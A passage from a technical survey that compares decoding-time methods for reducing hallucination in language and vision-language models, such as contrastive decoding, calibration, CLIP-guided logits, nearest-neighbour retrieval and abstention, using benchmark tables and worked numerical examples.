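Captions are a better test than yes-or-no questions in one respect, because a model can't improve its score by leaning towards one answer. Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO photos, with μ set to 0.1. The table gives CHAIR_s, the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the photo.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
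| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Mask alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. SID beat the mask alone on LLaVA, but with 500 captions the margin could be due to chance. On the two newer models, the mask alone beat both contrastive methods by 3.5 to 6.1 points. Both methods include the mask, so the subtraction seems to have undone much of the mask's benefit.

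A further control on LLaVA kept the mask but replaced the contrastive correction with random numbers of about the same average and spread. Random numbers matched to visual contrast scored 51.4, against 57.2 for visual contrast itself. Those matched to SID scored 51.5, against 51.8 for SID. These results suggest that the captions gain nothing from the content of either correction, although the random numbers may have worked mainly by disturbing the model very little.

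The contrastive methods in these tests sampled their captions, so the table doesn't show how they perform with greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues tested this and found that both visual contrast and SID made captions worse. The SID result contradicts Huo and colleagues, who had reported an improvement under greedy decoding, and the disagreement remains unexplained.

Bendre and colleagues also checked whether the contrast raised or lowered the logits of individual object words. At each step, they took the ten most likely tokens and kept those that named objects. They expected a working method to raise the logits of real objects and lower those of invented ones, but found this pattern clearly in only one of nine combinations of model and method, SID on LLaVA. There, the logits rose for 58.7% of the real objects and 38.8% of the invented ones.

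This standard may be too strict. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a correction can favor real objects over invented ones even if it raises the logits of both. SID did this on all three models. On InternVL3, for example, it raised the logits of real objects by 1.08 on average and those of invented objects by 0.43. SID's correction probably contains some information about the picture, but too little to make up for its other effects on the caption.

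The analysis of ranking scores and layers covers only one model and one benchmark, so it can't show that the corrections are equally uninformative in larger or newer models. CHAIR also misses any invented object that isn't among its 80 object types or their listed synonyms.

### Why the caption scores differ so much

Both studies tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on captions, but Yin and colleagues report a CHAIR_s of 21.6 and Bendre and colleagues report 50.0. The most likely reason is caption length, since CHAIR_s counts a caption as a failure if it contains a single mistake, and longer captions have more room for one.

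*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) measured this effect on the same model by using the prompt "Describe this image in detail" for 400 photos and changing only the maximum number of tokens.

| Limit | Average words (greedy) | CHAIR_s, greedy | CHAIR_s, visual contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 49.5 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| 80 tokens | 60.8 | 36.5 | 38.5 |
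| 128 tokens | 84.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |

Doubling the limit from 64 to 128 tokens nearly doubled the score. Bendre and colleagues used the same prompt with a limit of 1,024 tokens, which lets the model finish its description, and their score of 50.0 is close to the bottom row. Yin and colleagues don't give their prompt or limit. Their score of 21.6 is below the 64-token result, which suggests short captions, perhaps from a prompt that asked for less detail.

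*Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) reports CHAIR separately for limits of 64 and 512 tokens, because both the limit and the wording of the prompt affect the score. *Beyond Single Models* (2025) uses the same two limits and finds a large difference in scores between them. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, but a comparison within one paper can be sound if every method had the same prompt and limit.

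Visual contrast gave no clear gain over greedy decoding at any of the three lengths Sandhu and colleagues tested. It also increased the share of mentioned objects that were invented, from 10.7% to 13.0% at 64 tokens and from 17.9% to 19.5% at 128.

### Do better contrasts pass the same tests?

These results count against using noise or misleading instructions as the contrast and, less clearly, against SID. A better-designed contrast might still work, and several teams have tried to build one. For each, it is useful to check whether it beats greedy decoding and leaves correct answers unchanged.

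The strongest results come from attention-steerable contrastive decoding, which Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) describe in *ASCD*. Some of a transformer's many parallel attention units, called heads, attend far more to text than to the image. The method finds these heads in advance, using a set of reference images. It then makes two altered predictions at every token. For the preferred prediction, it strengthens these heads' attention to the image. For the reference prediction, it weakens all heads' attention to the few image tokens that the model relies on most. The weighted formula and a mask combine the two predictions.

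This method beat greedy decoding on captions, lowering CHAIR_s from 53.2 to 35.6 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 31.2 to 24.4 on Qwen2.5-VL. In the same tests, the noise version of visual contrast raised LLaVA's score to 56.8, so a team with its own contrastive method also found that version worse than greedy decoding.

The POPE result is less impressive. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 85.4% to 86.5%, slightly less than Bendre and colleagues gained with a single constant. The reported accuracy and F1 imply that hallucination increased here too, with the model answering yes to about 11% of questions about absent objects, up from 6%.

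The caption gain is much too large to come from the mask or a weak baseline, but shorter captions could explain some of it. The main paper reports neither caption length nor recall, the share of objects in the picture that the captions mention. Both matter because a lower CHAIR_s can come with shorter, less complete captions. When Sandhu and colleagues fine-tuned selected attention heads in LLaVA and added a penalty during decoding, CHAIR_s fell from 37.0 to 23.0, but average caption length also fell from 61 words to 30, and recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70.

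As a control, Wang and colleagues steered randomly chosen heads or hid randomly chosen image tokens, and both worked less well than targeting the selected ones. This supports their choice of what to steer, but it doesn't show that the subtraction is necessary, because the method also improves the preferred prediction directly. LLaVA's scores on five general tests stayed about the same or rose slightly. Because these scores are averages, some right answers may have turned wrong while a similar number of wrong ones turned right.

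In *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) replace the noise with learned errors. In LLaVA, a small module called the projector converts image features into tokens for the language model. The researchers train one copy of the projector on correct answers and another on hallucinated answers, then subtract the prediction made with the second copy from the one made with the first. This resembles training a text model to fabricate, but the language model itself doesn't change.

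Trained on one dataset, BPO, the method raised LLaVA's accuracy on POPE from 86.7% to 87.7% for random questions, from 84.7% to 86.2% for popular ones, and from 83.5% to 83.7% for adversarial ones. The baseline scores are close to those that Yin and colleagues got with greedy decoding, so the comparison is probably fair. By the same calculation as before, the share of absent objects that the model said were present fell from about 9% to 6% on the popular questions, so hallucination did decrease there. On the adversarial questions, that share rose from about 9% to 11%.

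This gain may depend little on learning from hallucinations. As a control, Chen and colleagues subtracted the model's prediction for a different, randomly chosen picture. This produced most of the gain, raising accuracy from 84.7% with no contrast to 86.1%, compared with 86.3% for the learned errors. They label these as adversarial results, but the baseline matches the one for the popular set.

The learned version was better at preserving other abilities. On SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding, it scored 58.6%, the same as the plain model, compared with 57.4% using the random picture and 57.0% using noise. On MM-Vet, which has open-ended questions, it raised the score from 23.7 to 29.4. But ordinary preference training on the same data reached 29.7 without any contrast, so the gain may come from the data.

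*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) uses the contrast mainly to measure how much each token depends on the image. It computes the token's log-probability with the image and again with the image features set to zero, then takes the difference. In LLaVA's descriptions, the difference averaged 0.39 in the first half and 0.07 in the second, which may be another reason why long captions contain more hallucinations.

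The contrast is a weak detector of individual hallucinations. On 50 photos, it scored 0.588 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Zhao and colleagues point out that entropy scored only 0.380, but a score that far below 0.5 means that entropy works in reverse. Flipping it would give 0.620, which is better than the contrast.

Their decoding method, SAFE, penalises tokens that depend little on the image. They compared it with sampling and beam search but not with greedy decoding, so it doesn't answer the first question. Against beam search, the results for LLaVA were mixed:

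| Measure | Beam search | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, random | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| POPE accuracy, adversarial | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| CHAIR_s | 56.2 | 53.0 |
| Recall in captions | 76.4 | 74.6 |
| Average caption length | 102.6 | 95.3 |
| Invented objects per 100 tokens | 16.2 | 16.0 |

On POPE's adversarial questions, SAFE had the familiar effect of making LLaVA say yes more often. LLaVA confirmed more of the objects that were present (82% instead of 76%), but also more of the absent ones (about 17% instead of 9%). In the captions, the improvement almost disappears after adjusting for length.

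SAFE did far better on MMHal-Bench, which has open-ended questions: the share of hallucinated answers fell from 76% to 44%. Zhao and colleagues advise caution because a single GPT-based judge marked only 96 answers and may have favoured short, careful ones. Still, this is the only large gain in their study, and the test would be worth repeating with human judges.

### What a convincing test needs

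Yin and colleagues propose that researchers account for the decoding strategy, check for one-sided changes in the answers, and report how many correct answers a method breaks. Together with the later controls, this gives a fairly short list of requirements:

- Compare the method with greedy decoding. If it samples, also run the mask with no subtraction.
- On yes-or-no questions, report the "yes" rate and the share of absent objects that the model confirms. Include at least one dataset where the plain model says "yes" too often and one where it says "yes" too rarely.
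- Add a constant to every margin, chosen on separate questions, and see whether the method beats it.
- Replace the correction with random numbers of the same size.
- Count the answers that change from right to wrong as well as those that change from wrong to right.
- For captions, give every method the same prompt and token limit, and report length and recall next to CHAIR. People should read some of the captions too, to catch invented objects outside the 80 types.

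These tests need no new benchmark, and the constant needs no second prediction. A method could pass them, since subtraction did improve on the mask alone in O'Brien and Lewis' maths tests. MACD, the video method from the previous section, is a good candidate for the full set. The plain model answered "yes" too often in MACD's version of POPE, so the first constant to try is one that pushes towards "no".

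## What do adding evidence and recalibrating probabilities change?

Adding a single constant to every margin beat the contrastive methods on POPE, but Bendre and colleagues needed the correct answers to choose the best constant. A 2021 method estimates a similar constant without correct answers. It belongs to a group of methods that try to cancel a bias in the model's scores. Another group adds evidence from outside the model, such as stored text or a separate image classifier.

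### Dividing out a bias

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied how GPT-3 learned a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. When a small version of GPT-3 labelled film reviews as positive or negative, reordering four examples could move its accuracy from 54% to 93%. GPT-3 was biased towards answers that were frequent in the prompt, close to its end or common in the training data.

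Their remedy, contextual calibration, has three steps:

1. Keep the prompt but replace the real input with something meaningless, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each possible answer. In one case GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, although "N/A" is neither positive nor negative.
3. For each real input, divide every answer's probability by the recorded one and choose the highest result.

Zhao and colleagues compare this to zeroing a weighing scale, and they point out that it isn't calibration in the statistical sense.

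With only two possible answers, the division only moves the threshold between them. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when the question is "N/A", the correction turns every "yes" with a probability below 0.70 into a "no". The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Question | Correct answer | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | No | 0.60 | 0.39 | Fixed |
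| Is Canberra further south than Sydney? | Yes | 0.65 | 0.44 | Broken |
| Is Australia in the southern hemisphere? | Yes | 0.95 | 0.89 | None |

For the first question, "yes" scores 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 and "no" scores 0.40/0.30 = 1.33, so the answer becomes "no". The same division makes the second answer wrong. The correction improves accuracy only if more of the "yes" answers with probabilities between 0.50 and 0.70 are wrong than right, and we can't tell whether they are from the response to "N/A".

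Recalibration usually improved GPT-3's accuracy. Without examples in the prompt, the largest model's accuracy at sorting news by topic rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. On LAMA, the test closest to factual recall, the model completes sentences like "Obama was born in". Accuracy there rose from 23.5% to 30.1% without examples, but fell from 62.0% to 61.8% with four examples. The largest drop for a GPT-3 model was from 97.9% to 95.5%, in one setting of a test on extracting departure dates from flight requests. These figures are averages, so they don't show how many answers changed from right to wrong.

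A meaningless input can also introduce its own bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a test of whether one sentence follows from another. If both sentences are "N/A", the model leans towards "entailment" because they match. Dividing by this prediction then penalises "entailment" on real sentences. Contextual calibration failed to correct the bias on QNLI, a test that pairs questions with sentences.

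Contextual calibration divides one probability by another, which is the same as subtracting their logarithms, so it uses the original log-ratio of contrastive decoding with a blank question as the amateur. It has no plausibility mask, which hardly matters when choosing between "Positive" and "Negative", but over a full vocabulary the ratio can favour a very improbable token. This may be why Zhao and colleagues got better results on open-ended answers by subtracting the probabilities themselves. Source-contrastive translation avoids the problem in the same way.

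### Why temperature can't change a greedy answer

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction for overconfidence, but it can't correct a wrong answer that the model ranks first. In the Sydney question, "yes" has a margin over "no" of ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. A temperature of T changes the margin to 0.41/T, so "yes" still ranks first for every positive T. Contextual calibration subtracts ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, which makes the margin −0.44 and changes the answer to "no".

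| Correction | Margin | Probability of "yes" | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.60 | Yes |
| T = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | Yes |
| T = 5 | 0.08 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Contextual calibration | −0.44 | 0.39 | No |

The same holds for longer answers. If the first token doesn't change, the model predicts the second token from the same text, so that token doesn't change either, and so on to the end. Greedy decoding therefore produces the same answer at every temperature.

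Temperature does affect sampling, and it can make wrong answers more frequent. At T = 0.5, the model would wrongly answer "yes" 69% of the time instead of 60%. A single temperature can make a model's confidence more accurate on average, but it carries no information about which answer is true.

### When one answer has many wordings

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) corrected a different bias, which arises because a model spreads its probability over every way of wording an answer. In their example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model might give more probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and this leaves less for "whirlpool bath".

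Their score compares each option's probability after the question with its probability after a generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:".

P(answer | question) / P(answer | lead-in)

Domain-conditional pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after the question to its probability after the lead-in. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0002 after the question and 0.000001 after the lead-in, while "puddle" has 0.002 and 0.0005. "Puddle" is ten times as probable as "whirlpool bath" after the question, but its ratio is 4, compared with 200 for "whirlpool bath".

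The results for the largest GPT-3 model, with no examples in the prompt, show a clear pattern:

| Test | Most probable option | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge, hard | 40.2 | 45.5 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge, easy | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 53.5 |

The division helped on the harder science questions and hurt on the easier ones, just as subtracting a small model's scores did for O'Brien and Lewis. Holtzman and colleagues found that many correct answers in the easy set are stock phrases, such as a description of how clouds form. These phrases are probable even without the question, so the division penalises them. In HellaSwag, many wrong options are recognisable by their strange English, and dividing by the probability of the wording removes that clue.

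It is less certain that competing wordings explain the gains. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues used questions about causes, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. They reversed the questions, so that each option began a sentence ending in "the bar closed". The model then scores the same words after every option, so the options no longer compete. If competition were the main problem, plain probability should do better on the reversed questions. It did for four of the eight models, tied for one, and did worse for three, including the two largest.

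Both corrections choose among listed answers or adjust the first token of a short answer. Their results are evidence about bias in GPT-2 and GPT-3 more than about hallucination in long text.

### Checking each word against the picture

Image captions offer a more direct test, because a separate model can score how well a word fits the picture. The best-known scorer is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Curing Semantic Drift*, use a similar model from Google, SigLIP, in a method called dynamic logits calibration. After the first three tokens of a caption, it repeats these steps:

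1. Take the 50 most likely next tokens.
2. For each, score how well the image matches the last eight tokens with the candidate added, and how well it matches the candidate alone. Call the average of the two scores S.
3. Compute B, the average match between the image and the recent text.
4. Express the candidate's advantage as v = (S − B)/(1 − B).
5. Set the strength of the correction to g = 3(1 − B)², so that it grows when the recent text fits the image badly.
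6. Multiply the candidate's logit by exp(g × σ(v)), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, B is 0.25. "Fork" has a logit of 20 and an image score of 0.20, while "bowl" has a logit of 19 and an image score of 0.30. Multiplying the logit for "fork" by 2.26 gives 45.2, and multiplying the logit for "bowl" by 2.39 gives 45.4, so the caption mentions the bowl.

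The formula also does something unrelated to the picture. Because σ is never negative, every multiplier is above one. If both words had scored 0.25, both logits would have grown by a factor of 2.33, and the probability of "fork" relative to "bowl" would have risen from 0.73 to 0.91. That is the effect of lowering the temperature to 0.43. Multiplication also goes wrong for a negative logit, which falls further the better the word fits the image. (The top candidates may rarely have negative logits, but nothing in the formula rules it out.)

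This sharpening matters because Chen and colleagues' main baseline was plain sampling from the full distribution. The table gives CHAIR_s, the percentage of captions with an invented object, with captions limited to 512 tokens.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 52.3 | 56.2 | 35.2 |
| Noise method | 56.5 | 62.0 | 31.9 |
| SID | 51.1 | 58.9 | 33.5 |
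| Dynamic logits calibration | 38.4 | 51.8 | 31.6 |

A lower temperature alone would probably have produced some of this improvement. Chen and colleagues' experiment on the strength of the correction is consistent with this. As they raised the constant in step 5 from 1 to 5, LLaVA's score improved from 41.8 to 37.5 under sampling but worsened from 33.8 to 36.8 under greedy decoding, where sharpening has no effect.

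The image scores do seem to help, though. That experiment doesn't include plain greedy decoding, but two studies in the previous sections report a score of about 50 for it on LLaVA's long captions, far above 33.8. Shorter captions may explain part of the gap, since Chen and colleagues say their method shortens some models' descriptions.

The gain on POPE is harder to interpret. LLaVA's F1 rose from 84.2 to 88.1 on the random questions and from 77.8 to 79.7 on the adversarial ones, again compared with sampling. But the published procedure does not adjust the first three tokens, and the answer to a POPE question is normally the first token. Unless those runs used different settings, the correction would start too late to change a "yes" or "no". On MME, the method slightly lowered scores for numerical calculation and reasoning about code, where resemblance to the picture is a poor guide to the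 answer.

### Errors inherited from the scorer

This kind of correction can be no better than the model that supplies the scores. Replacing SigLIP with a version of CLIP lowered LLaVA's CHAIR_s from 39.4 to 36.6. In an earlier test of the same idea, *Seeing is Believing* (2024), SigLIP did better than CLIP. Greedy decoding scored 44.7, guidance from SigLIP lowered this to 29.7, and guidance from CLIP lowered it to 32.8. That version of CLIP is also the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, so part of the missing information was already available to LLaVA.

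Giving the scorer more influence doesn't always help. In Chen and colleagues' speed tests, CHAIR_s fell from 41.2 with 10 candidates to 35.8 with 50, then rose to 39.8 with 200. They think the extra candidates are mostly improbable tokens that interfere with the selection.

Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models*, limit the scorer more tightly. Their method looks at the ten most likely tokens, uses a dictionary to find those that name objects, and asks CLIP how well the image matches "a photo of" each one. It stretches the CLIP scores to cover the same range as the objects' logits, then averages the two:

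new logit = H × CLIP score + (1 − H) × old logit

H is the entropy of the model's choice among those objects, scaled to lie between zero and one. If the model strongly prefers one object, CLIP has little influence. No object can end up with a higher logit than the leading object had before.

LLaVA's CHAIR_s fell from 20.4 with greedy decoding to 14.3. Beam search, at 19.5, is the fairer baseline because the method used three beams. Giving CLIP more influence again made the results worse. The score was 16.0 with 50 candidates, and using CLIP alone to choose often degraded the captions. This may be partly because stretching the scores gives the best-matching object the top score even if none of the candidates is in the picture.

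This study also provides some evidence about harm. OPOPE, a variant of POPE, checks whether a caption mentions particular objects, some in the picture and some not. If half are present, as in POPE, the reported accuracy and precision imply that LLaVA's captions mentioned about 64% of the present objects with beam search and 65% with the method. The share of absent objects mentioned fell from 5.2% to 4.4%. The method apparently removed invented objects without making the model leave out real ones. The gain is small and the models all date from 2023, but many contrastive methods failed this test. Tamjidi and colleagues add that their method does little for yes-or-no questions and doesn't check colours or sizes.

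### Mixing in stored text

A nearest-neighbour language model gets its extra evidence from a large store of text. For every position in the store, it keeps the model's internal numbers for the preceding words, together with the word that actually came next. When the model writes, it looks up the stored positions most similar to its current one and turns their next words into a probability distribution q, in which closer matches count for more. It then mixes this with its own distribution p:

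(1 − a) p(w) + a q(w)

where a is the share given to the stored text.

In the example from the first section, the model gives Sydney 0.665 and Canberra 0.245. Suppose the stored text gives Canberra 0.90 and Sydney 0.05. With a = 0.25, Sydney still leads by 0.51 to 0.41. Canberra, the correct answer, overtakes Sydney only when a exceeds about a third.

*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a small GPT-2 with 117 million stored positions from Wikipedia and a = 0.25. The mixture predicted real Wikipedia text better on average, lowering perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. But the 150-token continuations it generated were no better. Three professional English teachers or editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations and chose the plain model's 51% of the time. The overlap between names in the generated text and those in the real article,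 a rough check for invented names, fell from 0.14 to 0.13.

One reason is that the mixture lowered the probability of the correct next token at 58% of positions. Perplexity can still improve because some gains are much larger than the losses. A token that the stored text doesn't support loses at most a quarter of its probability, while a token with a probability of 0.002 rises to about 0.20, a hundredfold gain, if the stored text gives it 0.80. Such gains outweigh the more frequent small losses in the average, but generating good text requires nearly every token to be good.

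Looking up stored text also became less reliable as the model wrote more. The entropy of q rose faster than that of p, so the matches predicted the next word less definitely. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's writing drifts away from anything in the store, so even the closest matches are poor. If the text already contains an error, the lookup may find passages that make similar errors more likely.

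The result was similar for TRIME, a model that learns to use stored text during training. Its perplexity fell from 17.0 to 15.5, but the writing scores stayed level or dropped slightly. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the judges often found it hard to choose between two bad texts. A stronger model might recover better from a poor match.

### Adding the option not to answer

Sometimes neither the model nor the supplied passage contains the answer, and all the methods so far would still produce one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, add a prediction that favours declining. Despite its name, contrastive decoding with abstention takes a weighted average of logits from three prompts:

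w_p × memory + w_c × passage + (1 − w_p − w_c) × abstention

The first prompt contains only the question, the second adds the passage, and the third also instructs the model to abstain if it can't answer.

The weights depend on how much the real input reduces the model's uncertainty. As in contextual calibration, the method replaces the question and passage with placeholders and measures the entropy of the resulting prediction. If the entropy is 4 with placeholders and 0.8 with the real passage, the passage has removed a share r_c = 0.8 of the uncertainty. The weights are then

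w_p = r_p² / (r_p + r_c) and w_c = r_c² / (r_p + r_c)

where r_p is the corresponding share for memory. (The paper's formula for r subtracts the other way round, which would reward uncertainty and contradicts its explanation.)

| Case | r_p | r_c | Memory | Passage | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage contains the answer | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Neither source helps | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.83 |

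Kim and colleagues built a test in which they controlled what the model could know. They kept questions that the model either answered reliably from memory or never got right, and paired each with a relevant and an irrelevant passage. A quarter of the resulting cases had no usable source. The shares below, for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, follow from the reported scores. (The printed definition of one score, coverage, doesn't fit the paper's other figures, which agree if it counts only correct answers and justified abstentions.)

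| Method | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and passage, no abstention | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Abstaining prompt alone | 51% | 38% | 76% |
| Most certain of the three prompts | 65% | 23% | 64% |
| Contrastive decoding with abstention | 70% | 20% | 61% |

The first row shows an earlier method that mixes the memory and passage predictions. Adding abstention cut wrong answers from about 38% to 18% of all cases, but also cut correct ones from 62% to 52%. The model avoided roughly two errors for every correct answer it lost. That is a good exchange for medical questions, but perhaps less so when a wrong answer would do little harm.

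Much of the benefit comes from having the three prompts. The method in the third row uses only the prompt that gives the most certain first token, and its results are fairly close to those of the full mixture. The balance also varies between models. On HotpotQA, Llama 2 7B with the full method declined only about 31% of the unanswerable questions.

Accuracy over all cases fell from 52% to 38% without the placeholders, but this comparison probably exaggerates their value, because the version without them used raw entropy as the weight, which favours the less certain source. Huang's more basic objection is that the weights can't show that a source is true. Kim and colleagues assumed that every passage was factual. A passage with a wrong date could reduce the model's uncertainty as much as a correct one, and would then get the same weight.

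### Adding and subtracting on paper

Unlike subtraction, mixing probabilities guarantees that a token keeps at least 1 − a of its original probability, because q can't be negative. At a = 0.25, a token keeps at least three quarters of its original probability, and a token whose probability leads all others by more than 1/3 stays in first place whatever the added source predicts.

The Paris example from the section on supplied texts shows the difference. The model gives Paris 0.80, Lyon 0.15 and everything else 0.05. The two added sources in the table are wrong, giving Lyon 0.99 and Paris 0.001. The subtracted reference is right, giving Paris 0.95 and Lyon 0.01.

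| Rule | Paris | Lyon | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Mix probabilities, a = 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Average logits, a = 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Subtract logits, λ = 1 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

Averaging logits, as the abstention method does, has no such floor. A source that gives a token a probability near zero can outweigh the model's preference for it, even with a weight of one quarter. Still, Paris can lose first place only if the added source ranks another token above it. Subtraction displaced Paris even though the reference also ranked it first.

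The guarantee doesn't prevent false positives. If the added source gives 0.90 to a nonsensical word like "kettle", the mixture gives it at least 0.225, so sampling would produce it more than a fifth of the time. A plausibility mask on p would prevent that, but it would also remove correct answers to which the model assigns very low probability, the ones a store of text is most useful for supplying.

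The floor also applies to each token separately, so if the stored text fails to support 20 correct tokens in a row, the probability of writing all of them can fall to 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of what it was.

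## What do a model's probabilities mean after they have been reshaped?

A language model's next-token probabilities are forecasts, and pretraining tends to leave them well calibrated. Reshaping turns them into scores. These still add up to one, so they look like probabilities, but they aren't checked against how often the tokens turn out to be right.

In the worked example of contrastive decoding, the expert gave Canberra 0.60 and Sydney 0.25, and the contrast changed these to 0.41 and 0.50. If the expert is well calibrated and the amateur knows nothing that the expert doesn't, then in 100 such cases the expert's first choice is still right about 60 times and its second about 25. Neither new number is therefore a good measure of confidence.

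This can cause errors in any system that uses confidence to decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose tests that state a confidence target t, give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.5, a mistake loses one point. Answering Canberra then earns 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 points on average, so it is better than "I don't know". The reshaped probabilities put Canberra below the target and Sydney right at it, even though answering Sydney loses half a point on average.

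### Confidence under contrastive decoding

No one seems to have published figures for the calibration error of contrastive decoding. *Decoding Uncertainty* measures a related property, whether a model's uncertainty still separates its good answers from its bad ones. Uncertainty here is the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability. The test discards the most uncertain answers first and compares the quality of the rest with what a perfect ordering would give. A score of 100 is perfect, and a negative score means the model tends to be more certain of its worse answers. The last column gives the average entropy per token.

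| Model and decoding | Ranking, TriviaQA | Ranking, German to English | Entropy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, greedy | 63.0 | 46.5 | 0.13 |
| with a small amateur | 16.0 | 54.2 | 0.25 |
| with DoLa | 61.2 | 49.2 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, greedy | 20.8 | 82.3 | 0.80 |
| with a small amateur | 17.8 | −57.1 | 0.85 |
| with DoLa | 20.1 | 77.0 | 0.41 |

Subtracting a small model ruined the ranking on trivia for Llama 2 and reversed it on translation for Llama 3. It also improved one of the four rankings, so the effect is hard to predict. DoLa damaged the rankings much less, but it cut entropy by half or more. Judged by entropy alone, the model would seem more certain of its answers, but its probabilities were no better at separating right trivia answers from wrong ones.

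SLED, the other layer-based method in the comparison, gave Llama 2's trivia answers an average negative log-probability of −1,721. A negative log-probability can't be below zero, because the probability would then be greater than one. The software was probably returning scores without normalising them with softmax.

A simple precaution is to choose tokens with the reshaped scores but take the confidence from the original model. Contrastive search, an unrelated method that penalises repetition, also leaves the original probabilities unchanged. It ranked answers slightly better than greedy decoding on average for all three models in the study.

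Reshaping can also make a model's confidence more accurate. It probably did so on CommonsenseQA, where Chang and colleagues' contrastive method lowered perplexity but hardly changed accuracy.

### One token at a time, or the whole text

Squaring the probability of every token does not have the same effect as squaring the probability of the whole text, even though a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception.

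Suppose a model answers a question with one of four two-token texts. It begins with "Canberra" with probability 0.4 and then always adds a full stop. Otherwise it begins with "Perhaps" and adds Sydney, Melbourne or Perth with equal probability. Squaring the token probabilities and rescaling them is equivalent to sampling at temperature 0.5, and to contrastive decoding at λ = 1 with an amateur that gives every token in the vocabulary equal probability.

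| Text | Original | Squared token by token | Squared as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Perhaps Sydney | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Perhaps Melbourne | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Perhaps Perth | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Squaring token by token lowers the probability of "Canberra", while squaring whole texts raises it. Token by token, the first step squares 0.6 for "Perhaps" and 0.4 for "Canberra" to get 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. After "Perhaps", each of the three cities' probabilities falls from a third to a ninth, but rescaling returns it to a third. Squaring whole texts gives 0.16 for "Canberra" and 0.04 for each of the three others, which rescale to 0.57 and 0.14. "Canberra" gains because the other three texts split the 0.6 between them before squaring.

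*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general reason. Each step divides by its own total, and that total depends on the words so far. For contrastive decoding, the probability of a sampled text is

p+(text)^(1+λ) / p−(text)^λ ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

where Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the totals at each step. The first part is the contrastive score of the whole text. The totals differ from one text to another, so they change how often each text appears for reasons that have nothing to do with the contrast between the two models.

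The original method of Li and colleagues searched for the whole text with the highest total score, using beam search as an approximation. Methods that sample from the weighted form work token by token. Reshaping the probabilities of whole texts exactly would require summing over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate this by repeatedly rewriting a draft from a random point onwards, then keeping or rejecting each new version according to the relative probabilities. They report reasoning scores close to those from reinforcement learning, but *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that such samplers do not reach their target distribution with a realistic amount of computing.

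Even an exact method would favour answers that the model words consistently. If the model had ended its "Canberra" answers in many different ways but its "Sydney" answers in only one, squaring the probabilities of whole texts would have made Sydney, the wrong answer, more likely.

### A reward instead of a forecast

For one kind of expert and amateur, the contrastive score does have a clear meaning. The expert is a model after preference training, and the amateur is the same model before it. Preference training rewards answers that people like and penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. In theory, the best compromise is

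p+(text) ∝ p−(text) × exp(r/β)

where r is the reward for the text and β is the strength of the penalty. Rearranging shows that r equals β log(p+/p−), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The log-ratio thus reveals the reward that the model has learned, which researchers call its implicit reward.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) points out that contrastive decoding uses the same log-ratio, so it approximately maximises the implicit reward. Putting the equation above into the weighted form gives

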